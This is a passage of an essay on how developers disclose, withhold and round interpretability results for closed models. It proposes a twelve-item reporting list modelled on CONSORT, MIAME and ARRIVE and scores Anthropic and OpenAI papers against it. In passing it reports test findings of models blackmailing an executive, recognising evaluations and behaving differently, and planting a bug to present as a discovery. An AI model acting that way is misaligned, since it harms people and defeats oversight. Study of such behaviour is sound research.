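A second case from the same risk report concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close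 it was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It is hard to see what more a competitor would have learned from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

The same thing could happen in a table of steering results, though neither earlier case involves interpretability. Suppose a team steers 90 safety-relevant features and withholds 14 as too sensitive. If steering worked for 40 of the 76 published features and only 3 of the 14 withheld ones, the published success rate would be 53 percent, but the rate for all 90 would be 48 percent. The team could correct this by reporting that steering worked for 3 of the 14 withheld features, without naming them.

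### Between publishing and withholding

The easiest remedy is for developers to list what they left out and why, and to state whether it affects the conclusion. METR already does this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the cuts: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust that statement, but they know which omissions it covers.

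A list of withheld evidence can't replace the evidence when the cuts are large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to accept METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

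Anthropic's preferred substitute for publication is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them report their reasoned conclusions. Access makes omissions easier to catch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, and a reviewer with both can tell whether the cuts change what a reader would conclude. The main weakness is one Cotra points out: outsiders who see only the verdict can't tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and concedes that METR didn't share its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation. For an interpretability paper, a reviewer's confirmation is most useful for the items in the upper half of the table, such as the weights and the full dictionary, and is a poor reason to leave out a dead fraction that the developer could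 print.

Rounding works well where an exact figure would reveal too much. In the compute-equivalent example, if the developer reported a ratio of "between 5 and 10" instead of 6.7, the same calculation would put the model's loss anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.4. With an exponent of 0.05, that range corresponds to a more than thousandfold difference in compute, which is too wide to reveal much about the model's actual compute. Readers would still learn that the dictionary loses a great deal. The developer has to choose the width of the range before seeing which end is more flattering. A bound such as "at least 65 percent" should come with an upper limit.

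Delaying disclosure makes sense for secrets that lose their value over time. Sonnet's layer count was more useful to competitors in May 2024 than it is in December 2026, when much stronger models are on sale. Other secrets stay sensitive for longer, because a developer may reuse a design or a monitor in later models, and old weights can still be misused. A delay can also mean that readers get the data only after the developer has retired the model, when nobody can test its behaviour any more.

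A developer can make a promise of later release credible by setting the date in advance and publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of full results. The hash reveals nothing useful about a large table of results, but changing a single entry would change it. When the developer releases the table two years later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that no failed prompts were removed after it was published.

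## A minimum disclosure list modelled on other sciences

Developers can safely publish most of the numbers that readers need to judge an interpretability claim, but they have no agreed list of which ones to report. Genetics, medicine and animal research have had such lists for years. Those lists offer good models for individual items, but studies of their use show that a list achieves little when nobody checks researchers' answers.

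### MIAME: experiments too big to print

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment. Like a dictionary of latents, it produces far more results than a paper can show, so researchers choose which to discuss. In 2001, Brazma and colleagues proposed the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME) standard. It was meant to let other researchers interpret the data easily and verify the results independently, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of laboratory tests for liver damage from drugs. Researchers who follow MIAME provide the raw and processed data, a description of the samples, the designs of the experiment and the array, and the laboratory and data-processing methods.

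The Nature journals made the MIAME standard compulsory in 2002 and required authors to deposit their data in a public database before submitting a paper, as *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* recounts. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) made compliance mandatory at one genomics journal but was less strict about depositing data. It also exempted papers that used a microarray only to pick out one or a few genes, if the authors then validated those genes in much more depth. A similar exemption makes sense for interpretability papers that make only an existence claim.

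In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) were still asking journals to make data deposit a condition of publication. *Who Shares?* reports that only 25 percent of 11,603 microarray studies had linked records in the two main public databases. The share rose with each year of publication, and the 25 percent figure excludes data stored elsewhere or deposited without a link to the paper. Even so, support from leading journals did not make sharing universal.

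### CONSORT: accounting for every participant

Randomised clinical trials have had a reporting list, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), since 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a flow diagram. For each group in a trial, the diagram shows how many people were assigned to it, how many received the intended treatment and how many were included in the main analysis, with reasons for every loss.

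In a hypothetical trial, 200 people start taking a drug, 60 drop out because of side effects, and 105 of the remaining 140 recover. A paper could truthfully report that 75 percent of those who finished the treatment recovered. A participant flow diagram would show that the trial recorded a recovery for only 105 of the 200 who started, or 52.5 percent. A team that steers 50 features and reports on only 20 can mislead readers in the same way.

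CONSORT also tells authors to distinguish planned analyses from those they thought of later. Hopewell and colleagues stress that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality, because the report of a badly designed trial can comply by describing the design accurately.

Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, but the evidence for its effect is modest. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, but only five of those differences were statistically significant. The difference for participant flow was not significant, although that measure had one of the largest samples. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so journals with better reporting may have been more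 likely to endorse CONSORT. Three of the summary's five authors also led the CONSORT group.

Journals that endorse a reporting standard often fail to follow it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the reported outcomes with those specified in advance for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT standard, but 58 of the trials had undeclared discrepancies. The average trial added 5.4 outcomes without identifying them as new. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter. The discrepancies could be found only because the trial researchers had filed dated plans before their trials began, which is a good argument for preregistering steering experiments.

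A completed checklist does not prove compliance. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) examined 12 trials whose authors had submitted a CONSORT checklist. Six needed a specialised version of the checklist, and none used it. Of the other six, only one reported everything its authors had ticked among the six core items examined. The sample is tiny, but the trials appeared in journals that publish the checklists.

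### ARRIVE: a request compared with a requirement

ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments), first published in 2010, is a list of what researchers should report about animal experiments. More than 1,000 journals endorsed it within ten years. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless found that most papers in recent samples left out important details. Only 30 to 40 percent gave details of randomisation, about 20 percent covered blinding, and fewer than 10 percent justified the number of animals.

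The best test of a checklist comes from the journal *PLOS ONE*. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to either the journal's usual process or one in which staff also asked authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist for animal research. Staff did not compare the checklists with the manuscripts. None of the 672 accepted papers in either group complied fully. Full compliance is a harsh standard, so the results for the checklist's 38 separate parts are more informative. Compliance improved on only one part, which covers how researchers housed and cared for the animals, rising from 52.1 to 74.1 percent.

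Stricter enforcement seems to work better. In May 2013, the Nature journals made a ten-item checklist compulsory when authors revised their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares animal studies from before and after the change on four key items: randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions. Authors met the standard by stating whether they had taken each measure, even if they had not. The number of papers that covered all the relevant items rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181, or 17 percent. In similar papers from other journals, the number stayed at one. The comparison was not randomised, and more than four in five Nature papers still fell short, but the effect was much larger than that of the request at *PLOS ONE*.

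Percie du Sert and colleagues responded to this record by splitting ARRIVE into ten essential items and eleven recommended ones, so that editors can check the essential ones first. They also tell authors to state when they excluded no animals, because readers otherwise can't tell whether there were no exclusions or the paper didn't report them.

### NeurIPS: a checklist for machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about limitations, the assumptions behind proofs, reproducibility, access to code and data, and statistical significance, and briefly justify each answer. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist, but a "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection.

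Its effect is much less well documented than CONSORT's. Reviewers have to judge whether the answers are true. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference's submissions grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, and that reviewers of AI research often lack the time or resources to run the code even when authors share it.

Conference rules don't apply to papers that a company publishes on its own website, as Anthropic did with the Sonnet paper and does with its system cards. No editor can hold them back until the developer supplies a missing number. An interpretability disclosure list for closed models would therefore need another enforcer, such as an outside evaluator or the developer's own written policy.

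### Three proposals for interpretability

Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that the papers' methods made the two explanations impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses this case to argue for continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep criticising, replicating and correcting a paper after publication.

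One proposal is a shared platform for results that seldom become papers, such as failed replications and half-finished experiments. Researchers would also use it to propose reporting guidelines, debate them with links to evidence, and revise them. The platform would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it.

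Lan and colleagues offer sample guidelines rather than a finished standard. To prevent cherry-picking, they suggest testing a method on random or complete data and reporting the negative cases. They also want researchers to run their methods on random baselines and check whether a feature reappears when they retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The platform doesn't have users yet, and they acknowledge that it won't work without them.

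Lin and Liu propose a narrower norm, borrowed from economics, for papers that make causal claims. It has five requirements:

1. The abstract states whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the paper provides a test, an analysis of how the conclusions would change without it, or a finding that would count against it.
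5. The paper discusses what happens to its conclusions if key assumptions fail.

They ask NeurIPS and two other large conferences, ICLR and ICML, to add the norm to their checklists. A paper that makes only descriptive claims would be exempt.

Bai and colleagues built an AI agent that judges interpretability research by running its code. The agent checks whether the conclusions match the evidence, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. They tried it on 30 research outputs, 20 from AI agents and 10 from people. Human judges found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and reported 51 issues that the judges had missed. The judges were three of the paper's own authors, with one assigned to each output, so both counts need independent confirmation.

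One of the 51 is a small case of undisclosed selection. An AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a proposed circuit but didn't mention that the code had used only the first 20 examples. A rerun on the full data gave 0.72. The selection had made the result look worse, so nobody gained from the omission, but a reader of the report alone could not have discovered it.

### The parts a closed model blocks

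Lin and Liu's norm applies to proprietary models almost unchanged, because a developer can state its assumptions without revealing anything about the model. Outsiders can't test those assumptions on the model, but they can see whether the developer has tested them.

Outsiders could not do much of the continuous reviewing that Lan and colleagues propose if the model were closed. In one of their invented examples, researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that recognise a possible heart attack. An auditor repeats the experiment with a better measure and finds that several of those parts don't matter. To do this, the auditor needs the exact model, code and prompts. Without them, an outsider could only post a comment asking the developer to try the other measure.

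Checks that require running code are the most affected when a model is closed. When Bai and colleagues took away their agent's access to the code, or its ability to run it, its agreement with the human judges fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent, and it marked too many outputs as failures. Someone reading a paper about a closed model lacks the same access, and so should mark a missing number as "not stated" instead of assuming the worst. A developer could partly solve this by publishing its analysis code with a demonstration on an open model, or by letting an outside evaluator run such an agent on the developer's servers.

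### Twelve items

The following list combines the three proposals with lessons from the older standards and with measures that interpretability researchers already use. No journal, conference or developer has adopted it.

| Item | Claim it serves | Form of the number | Form that protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection rule | Any claim illustrated with examples | The rule, and whether the team chose it before or after seeing the results | The same, with sensitive topics described in general terms |
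| 2. Candidates examined | Prevalence | A count at each stage, from search to publication | The same counts, without the candidates |
| 3. Dead and readable fractions | Prevalence | Percent dead over a stated number of tokens; percent readable in a random sample of live latents | The same |
| 4. Score distribution with baseline | The descriptions fit the latents | Scores for a random sample, next to scores for shuffled descriptions | Every score, with a marker for each text left out |
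| 5. Variance explained | Completeness | Percent, with and without the largest direction, and the active latents per token | The same, without the raw squared error |
| 6. Downstream loss | Completeness | Increase in loss with the rebuilt activation, the average activation and zeros | The increases, without the model's actual loss |
| 7. Failure rate with prompt set | The method explains the model's behaviour | Successes out of all the prompts, with a reason for each failure | Sensitive prompts described by topic but still counted |
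| 8. Steering denominator | Causation | Outcomes for every feature steered, next to outcomes for random directions | Code numbers for sensitive features |
| 9. Simpler baselines | The method is worth using | Scores for the method and a simpler one on the same test | The difference between the scores |
| 10. Null results | Prevalence and causation | The number of failed or abandoned experiments, with a line on each | The count and subjects now, and details on a fixed later date |
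| 11. Assumptions | Causation and generality | A numbered list, with a test or a possible refutation for each | The same |
| 12. What was withheld | All of them | Each omission, the reason, and its effect on the conclusions | A general description that an outside reviewer has confirmed |

The assumptions come from Lin and Liu. The sample guidelines of Lan and colleagues cover the selection rule, the random baseline for scores, the comparison with other methods and the null results. Bai and colleagues' case of the first 20 examples shows why a failure rate needs a stated prompt set. The counts of candidates, failures and steering attempts apply CONSORT's flow diagram to latents and prompts. The fractions of dead and readable latents, variance explained and downstream loss come from research on SAEs and are not listed in any of the three proposals. The last item follows METR's practice of stating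 what it has cut from its reports.

The list should also adopt ARRIVE's rule requiring a response to every item. For each one, the developer gives the number or writes "not measured", "not applicable" or "withheld". The only drawback of writing "not measured" is some embarrassment for the developer, and readers learn that the developer isn't hiding an unflattering number.

### The list filled in for an invented paper

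Suppose a developer publishes a paper with the headline claim that flattery features control how much its closed model praises users. The model's dictionary has 8 million latents. The team ran 60 prompts about praise and noted the ten most active latents on each, which gave 600 entries. A flow table in the style of CONSORT follows them to publication:

| Stage | Started with | Dropped out | Left |
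|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 600 | 180 repeats | 420 |
| Reading | 420 | 245 with no clear pattern, 135 about something else | 40 |
| Steering | 40 | 17 with no effect, 6 that made the text incoherent, 5 with some other effect | 12 |
| Printing | 12 | 7 for lack of space | 5 |

The five transcripts in the paper therefore come from 420 latents. The developer completes the rest of the list as follows:

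| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Selection rule | The five clearest of the 12 successes, chosen after seeing the results |
| Candidates examined | 420, as in the flow table |
| Dead and readable fractions | 25% dead over 100 million tokens; 124 of 200 random live latents readable |
| Score distribution with baseline | Median detection accuracy 0.81, with a tenth of latents below 0.58; median 0.52 with shuffled descriptions |
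| Variance explained | 72%, or 55% without the largest direction, with 150 active latents per token |
| Downstream loss | Increases of 0.15 (rebuilt), 1.5 (average) and 7.5 (zeros) |
| Failure rate with prompt set | Attribution graphs failed on 78 of 100 prompts fixed in advance; an appendix gives the reasons |
| Steering denominator | Intended effect for 12 of 40 features and 3 of 40 random directions |
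| Simpler baselines | AUROC for detecting flattery: 0.97 for a linear probe, 0.91 for the best single latent |
| Null results | One: switching off all 12 successful features together did not reduce flattery |
| Assumptions | Four, including that the dictionary divides activations as the model does; 14 of the 40 features had no match in a second training run |
| What was withheld | Texts for 4 of the 40 features, because they come from customer chats; steering worked for one of the four, so the omission hardly changes the success rate |

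A reader can now check a good deal. The dictionary has 6 million live latents, and the 95 percent interval for the readable share runs from 55 to 68 percent, so about 3.3 to 4.1 million are readable. The loss recovered is 98 percent against a baseline of zeros but 90 percent against a baseline of the average activation. Steering beat random directions 12 to 3, a gap that would arise about 2 percent of the time if the two worked equally well.

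The steering result shows that some of these features can increase praise, but the null result counts against the headline claim that they control it in normal use, since the model went on flattering users without them. A developer who wanted to detect flattery would do better with the linear probe. Without the list, readers would have seen only five convincing transcripts. None of its entries reveals the model's size, loss or training data.

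### Box-ticking and immature methods

Evidence from medicine strongly supports critics of checklists. Authors tick items they haven't reported, journals endorse rules they don't apply, and a completed form may reassure editors into reading less carefully. Lin and Liu expect their own norm to carry the same risk, and want guidance to help reviewers tell substantive assumptions from empty ones. Bai and colleagues found that yes-or-no items are brittle when the evidence is mixed.

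Asking for numbers removes part of the problem, because the entries in a flow table have to add up, whereas a developer can tick a box beside "Did you report all steering attempts?" whether or not it did. If the invented table had listed 7 features with no effect instead of 17, readers could have caught the mistake without seeing the model. False numbers can also add up, so someone with access has to check a few entries, chosen at random after publication, against the developer's records. The contrast between *PLOS ONE* and the Nature journals suggests that a short list with some enforcement achieves more than a long one without it. Twelve items may already be too many, in which case an evaluator could start with the selection rule, the counts and the omissions.

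Another worry is that standards will tie a young field to methods that may not last. Researchers have already questioned whether they need SAEs, and a count of dead latents does not apply to a natural language autoencoder. Lan and colleagues reply that broad approaches such as steering and circuit discovery are likely to endure, and that guidelines should be minimal and open to constant revision. CONSORT's history supports the case for revision. Its editors have updated it three times, and the 2025 version added seven items and deleted one.

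The reply is convincing for most of the list. Whatever method a team uses, it is fair to ask how many candidates the team examined, how often the method failed and what the team left out. The dead fraction and the readable fraction are specific to dictionaries and will probably become outdated first. Developers using other tools can write "not applicable" and report the nearest equivalent, which for a natural language autoencoder would be its false-alarm rate. Early notes, like existence claims, can have a shorter list.

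### What European and Californian law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish these items for an interpretability paper.

Lan and colleagues point to Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They note that, according to official guidance, the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency this means. The article concerns these systems' outputs and proper use, so a developer can comply without publishing anything about a dictionary of latents. Separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to document their training, testing and evaluation results and give this documentation to regulators on request, but not to publish it.

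California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer on the twelfth item on the list. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of redaction they made and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules cover only the documents that the Act requires. A developer that cites interpretability results in a risk summary would have to explain any redactions there, but could publish the underlying paper without explaining what it left out. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a summary that presented hand-picked successes as typical. It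 doesn't require developers to state how many attempts they made.

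## Scoring published work against the list

Anthropic and OpenAI have published at least seven studies of closed models that readers can score against the twelve items. A study meets an item if it gives the number in the form listed. It partly meets the item if it gives only part of the number, gives it for a different model, or states that the team didn't measure it. An item doesn't apply if none of the study's claims depend on it. A few cells need the mark "unclear", which medical reviewers use when they can't establish whether something was disclosed.

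The first table covers the four works described in earlier sections. Google has no column because its dictionaries and its comparison of SAEs with linear probes used Gemma, its open model family, rather than Gemini.

| Item | Claude 3 Sonnet features (2024) | GPT-4 autoencoder (2024) | Circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Natural language autoencoders (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection rule | Partly: stated for four features and seven steering comparisons | Partly: random button, but no rule for which latents the viewer includes | Partly: admits the cases are successes | Partly: random tokens in one test, no rule for case studies |
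| 2. Candidates examined | Not met: no count of prompts or features searched | Partly: counts latents on display, not those examined | Not met: no count of prompts | Partly: five language-switching transcripts, but no count behind the macro example |
| 3. Dead and readable fractions | Partly: dead share only | Partly: dead share, and "many" latents hard to interpret | Not met: no readable share | Not applicable: no dictionary |
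| 4. Score distribution with baseline | Partly: random features against random neurons, in plots | Not met: tested explanations on GPT-2 | Partly: automated scores, in plots | Partly: checks claims about the text, not about beliefs |
| 5. Variance explained | Partly: a lower bound | Partly: total only | Partly: total only | Partly: total only |
| 6. Downstream loss | Not met | Partly: compute-equivalent figure and zero baseline | Partly: stated for the small research model | Unclear |
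| 7. Failure rate with prompt set | Not met: one "somewhat cherry-picked" prompt | Not applicable: explains no particular behaviour | Partly: "about a quarter" succeed, without a count | Partly: 2 false alarms in 50 for one kind of claim |
| 8. Steering denominator | Not met: transcripts without a number of attempts | Not applicable: no steering claim | Partly: removal effects on 20 prompts | Partly: edits to a planned rhyme worked about half the time |
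| 9. Simpler baselines | Partly: seven cases where features had already worked | Partly: word-pair baseline, on GPT-2 | Partly: single-layer transcoders, on the small model | Met: SAEs on the same audit |
| 10. Null results | Partly: missing London boroughs | Partly: many activations fit no single concept | Partly: describes blocked traces, no count | Partly: one test where it detected too little awareness |
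| 11. Assumptions | Partly: warns about feature splitting | Not applicable: descriptive claims | Partly: names frozen attention, tests some effects | Partly: tests for a private code |
| 12. What was withheld | Partly: an open-ended list | Partly: states how many latents are available, not why | Not met: left out a refusal prompt that didn't fit its account | Unclear |

### Introspection: one rate for two abilities

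*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, tests whether Claude models can notice when someone has changed their activations. In conversation, a true report about an internal state looks the same as an invented one, so the experiment injects a known concept against which the model's report can be checked.

To get a direction for a concept, the researchers record the model's activation just before it answers the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", then subtract the average activation for other concepts. They add this direction to the model's activations, tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought, and ask what it detects. Other experiments test whether models can distinguish an injected concept from text they have read, and whether they can raise a concept's activity when told to think about it.

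Transformer's news report *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* puts the success rate at about 20 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and much lower for less capable models. That figure is for the best injection settings, so the average over all settings tried would be lower. But Lindsey claims only that models can identify injected thoughts in certain scenarios, and calls the ability highly unreliable. This is an existence claim with a stated failure rate, which none of the three earlier works in the grid offers.

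Replications on open models show that a single rate can obscure differences between outcomes. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can detect that something is wrong even when they can't reliably name the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". If "apple" is one of the injected concepts, a model that always guesses it will be right once without having identified the concept. A fuller report would therefore separate three outcomes: noticed and named, noticed but misnamed, and not noticed.

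### Emotion concepts: a public selection rule and a rejected probe

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics. The direction for "desperate" is the model's average activation over the "desperate" stories minus the average over all the emotions. The researchers also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. Each direction is named after the emotion word used to produce it, so nobody has to interpret a latent, although quirks of the stories could still make the name inaccurate.

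In a test of preferences, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and its choices were used to give each activity an Elo rating. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with these ratings at 0.71, and activation along "hostile" at −0.74. The researchers then steered the model with 35 of the 171 directions. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across all 35 directions, the effect of steering closely tracked the direction's earlier correlation with the ratings (r = 0.85).

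Reporting all 35 directions is good practice. The researchers picked them to span positive and negative correlations, which is a sensible way to test for a trend but may have produced a higher r than 35 random directions would have.

The paper also describes six short cases from realistic transcripts. In one, the "desperate" direction becomes more active when the model notices that it has used 501,000 tokens of its budget. For each direction, the researchers ranked more than 6,000 evaluation transcripts by average activity, read the top 50, and picked cases from these that were "interesting or non-obvious". This is the only selection rule in the grid that earns a full mark. Readers can see from it that the cases show little about typical transcripts, since they all come from the top 1 percent for a direction. The paper doesn't state how many of each 50 matched the direction's name.

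For the blackmail experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final one recognised the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. In one scenario, the unsteered snapshot blackmailed an executive in 22 percent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. With the strongest steering away from "calm", the model often emailed the whole company about the executive's affair instead, which didn't count as blackmail. They explain this in the paper, which matters because a table of blackmail rates alone would have made that setting look safer than it was.

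The same paper contains one of the best-documented null results in the grid. The researchers trained a classifier to track a character's emotion even when the character doesn't express it. On held-out dialogues it was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent by chance. The accuracy table alone would have made the classifier look like a success, but the team also reported that the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

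They didn't run a simpler baseline for the geometry of the directions, in which similar emotions lie close together. They expected that a simple text-embedding model might show much the same structure, and testing this could have been quick.

### The workspace paper: every swap on display

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, here showing how much each number in the final layer's activation moves when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and 1,000 prompts:

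$$\mathbf{J}_l = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{\partial\, \mathbf{x}_{\text{final},\,u}}{\partial\, \mathbf{x}_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad u \ge t$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{l,t}$ is the activation at layer $l$ for token $t$, and $u$ is that token or any later one. To score every token in the vocabulary, researchers multiply an activation by $\mathbf{J}_l$, rescale the result and apply the model's output weights. In effect, each vocabulary token has a direction at each layer, which researchers can use to steer the model.

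In the paper's main test, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens readout, but not in the prompt or the answer. The researchers then swap the activation's amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions and leave the rest unchanged. For example, if the two directions were perpendicular unit vectors, an activation with 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The swap changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

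| Swap test | Successes |
|---|---|
| 50 two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 70% each |
| 192 trials on facts about four kinds of concept | 76 (40%) |
| – countries | 42 of 48 |
| – months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| – number words | 0 of 48 |
| The same 192 trials at double strength | 101 (53%) |

The paper reports the outcome of all 192 trials. The example in its main text, which swaps France for China, comes from the category with the highest success rate. Readers who saw only that example would expect swaps to work nearly every time.

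Combinations of about 25 J-lens directions, which the paper calls the J-space, account for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. This fits the paper's claim that a small part of the activation is responsible for most silent reasoning, though it would be a poor score for a dictionary. In a test on 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part of a concept's representation changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

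The evidence from audits is less complete. Gurnee and colleagues present six evaluation scenarios. In one, "panic" and "fake" appear in the readout as Claude Opus 4.6 decides to plant a bug and present it as a discovery. They don't state how many transcripts they searched. Some readouts make no sense to them, and they write, "We have not characterized this systematically". A transcript of 1,000 tokens, read at 25 layers with ten words each, gives a researcher 250,000 words to choose from. Finding a few sinister ones is therefore weak evidence unless the paper also reports how often such words appear in harmless transcripts.

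In one audit, the researchers suppressed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation" in Sonnet 4.5 during a blackmail test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison is with the untouched model. Suppressing the directions for an equal number of unrelated words would show how much of the rise came from the disturbance itself. The paper uses such controls in other experiments.

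The paper's comparisons with other methods are thorough. The J-lens beat two older lenses at recovering known intermediate concepts. An auditing agent using the J-lens did about as well as one using NLAs on four of six cases and worse on the other two, where it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10 against 10.0 and 9.9. The right answers came from the NLA study, so the test favoured NLAs.

Gurnee and colleagues released their code, their prompts and a demonstration on open models, so outsiders can check the method on any model except Claude. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the lens's average, and released code and lenses for an improved version.

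| Item | Introspection (2025) | Emotion concepts (2026) | Workspace (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection rule | Partly: best settings, described as such | Met: cases from the top 50 transcripts per direction | Partly: some random samples, no rule for audit cases |
| 2. Candidates examined | Not applicable: no search through features | Partly: counts transcripts read, not those that fit | Not met: no count behind audit cases |
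| 3. Dead and readable fractions | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly: says readability is unmeasured |
| 4. Score distribution with baseline | Not applicable | Partly: 12 scenarios for 12 of the 171 directions | Partly: recovery of known concepts, as averages |
| 5. Variance explained | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly: total only |
| 6. Downstream loss | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partly: effect of removing the J-space, not of keeping only it |
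| 7. Failure rate with prompt set | Met: about 20% succeed | Partly: correlations across six blackmail prompts | Met: all 192 swaps |
| 8. Steering denominator | Met: the rate covers every injected concept | Partly: all 35 directions for preferences, but mainly two for blackmail | Met: every swap, with control directions in several tests |
| 9. Simpler baselines | Not applicable: no rival method at issue | Not met: expects embeddings to do as well, untested | Met: older lenses, SAEs and NLAs |
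| 10. Null results | Partly: weak results for most models | Partly: one rejected classifier | Partly: number words, 0 of 48 |
| 11. Assumptions | Partly: defines what counts as introspection | Partly: discusses confounds in the stories | Partly: tests one rival explanation of the swaps |
| 12. What was withheld | Unclear | Unclear | Not met: lists what is released, not what is missing |

### What an open release changes

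Google's Gemma Scope 2, released with the model's weights and the dictionaries, is a useful comparison. Its report describes the test text more fully than the Sonnet paper does. But it would still score "partly" on the two reconstruction items, like most of the closed-model work, because it gives its results mostly as plots and lacks the second variance figure.

Openness didn't lead to a much fuller report, but Delisle and Tan could calculate the missing figure themselves, and anyone with the files can make most of the list's other measurements.

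Open weights can't fill every gap in disclosure, because they don't record how many prompts a team tried, which experiments it abandoned or why it chose its examples. For items 1, 2 and 10, readers of open work depend on the researchers' candour as much as readers of closed work do. The comparison is limited because Gemma Scope 2 is mainly a set of tools and makes few claims about behaviour.

### Has reporting improved?

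| Work | Items that apply | Met | Partly | Not met | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
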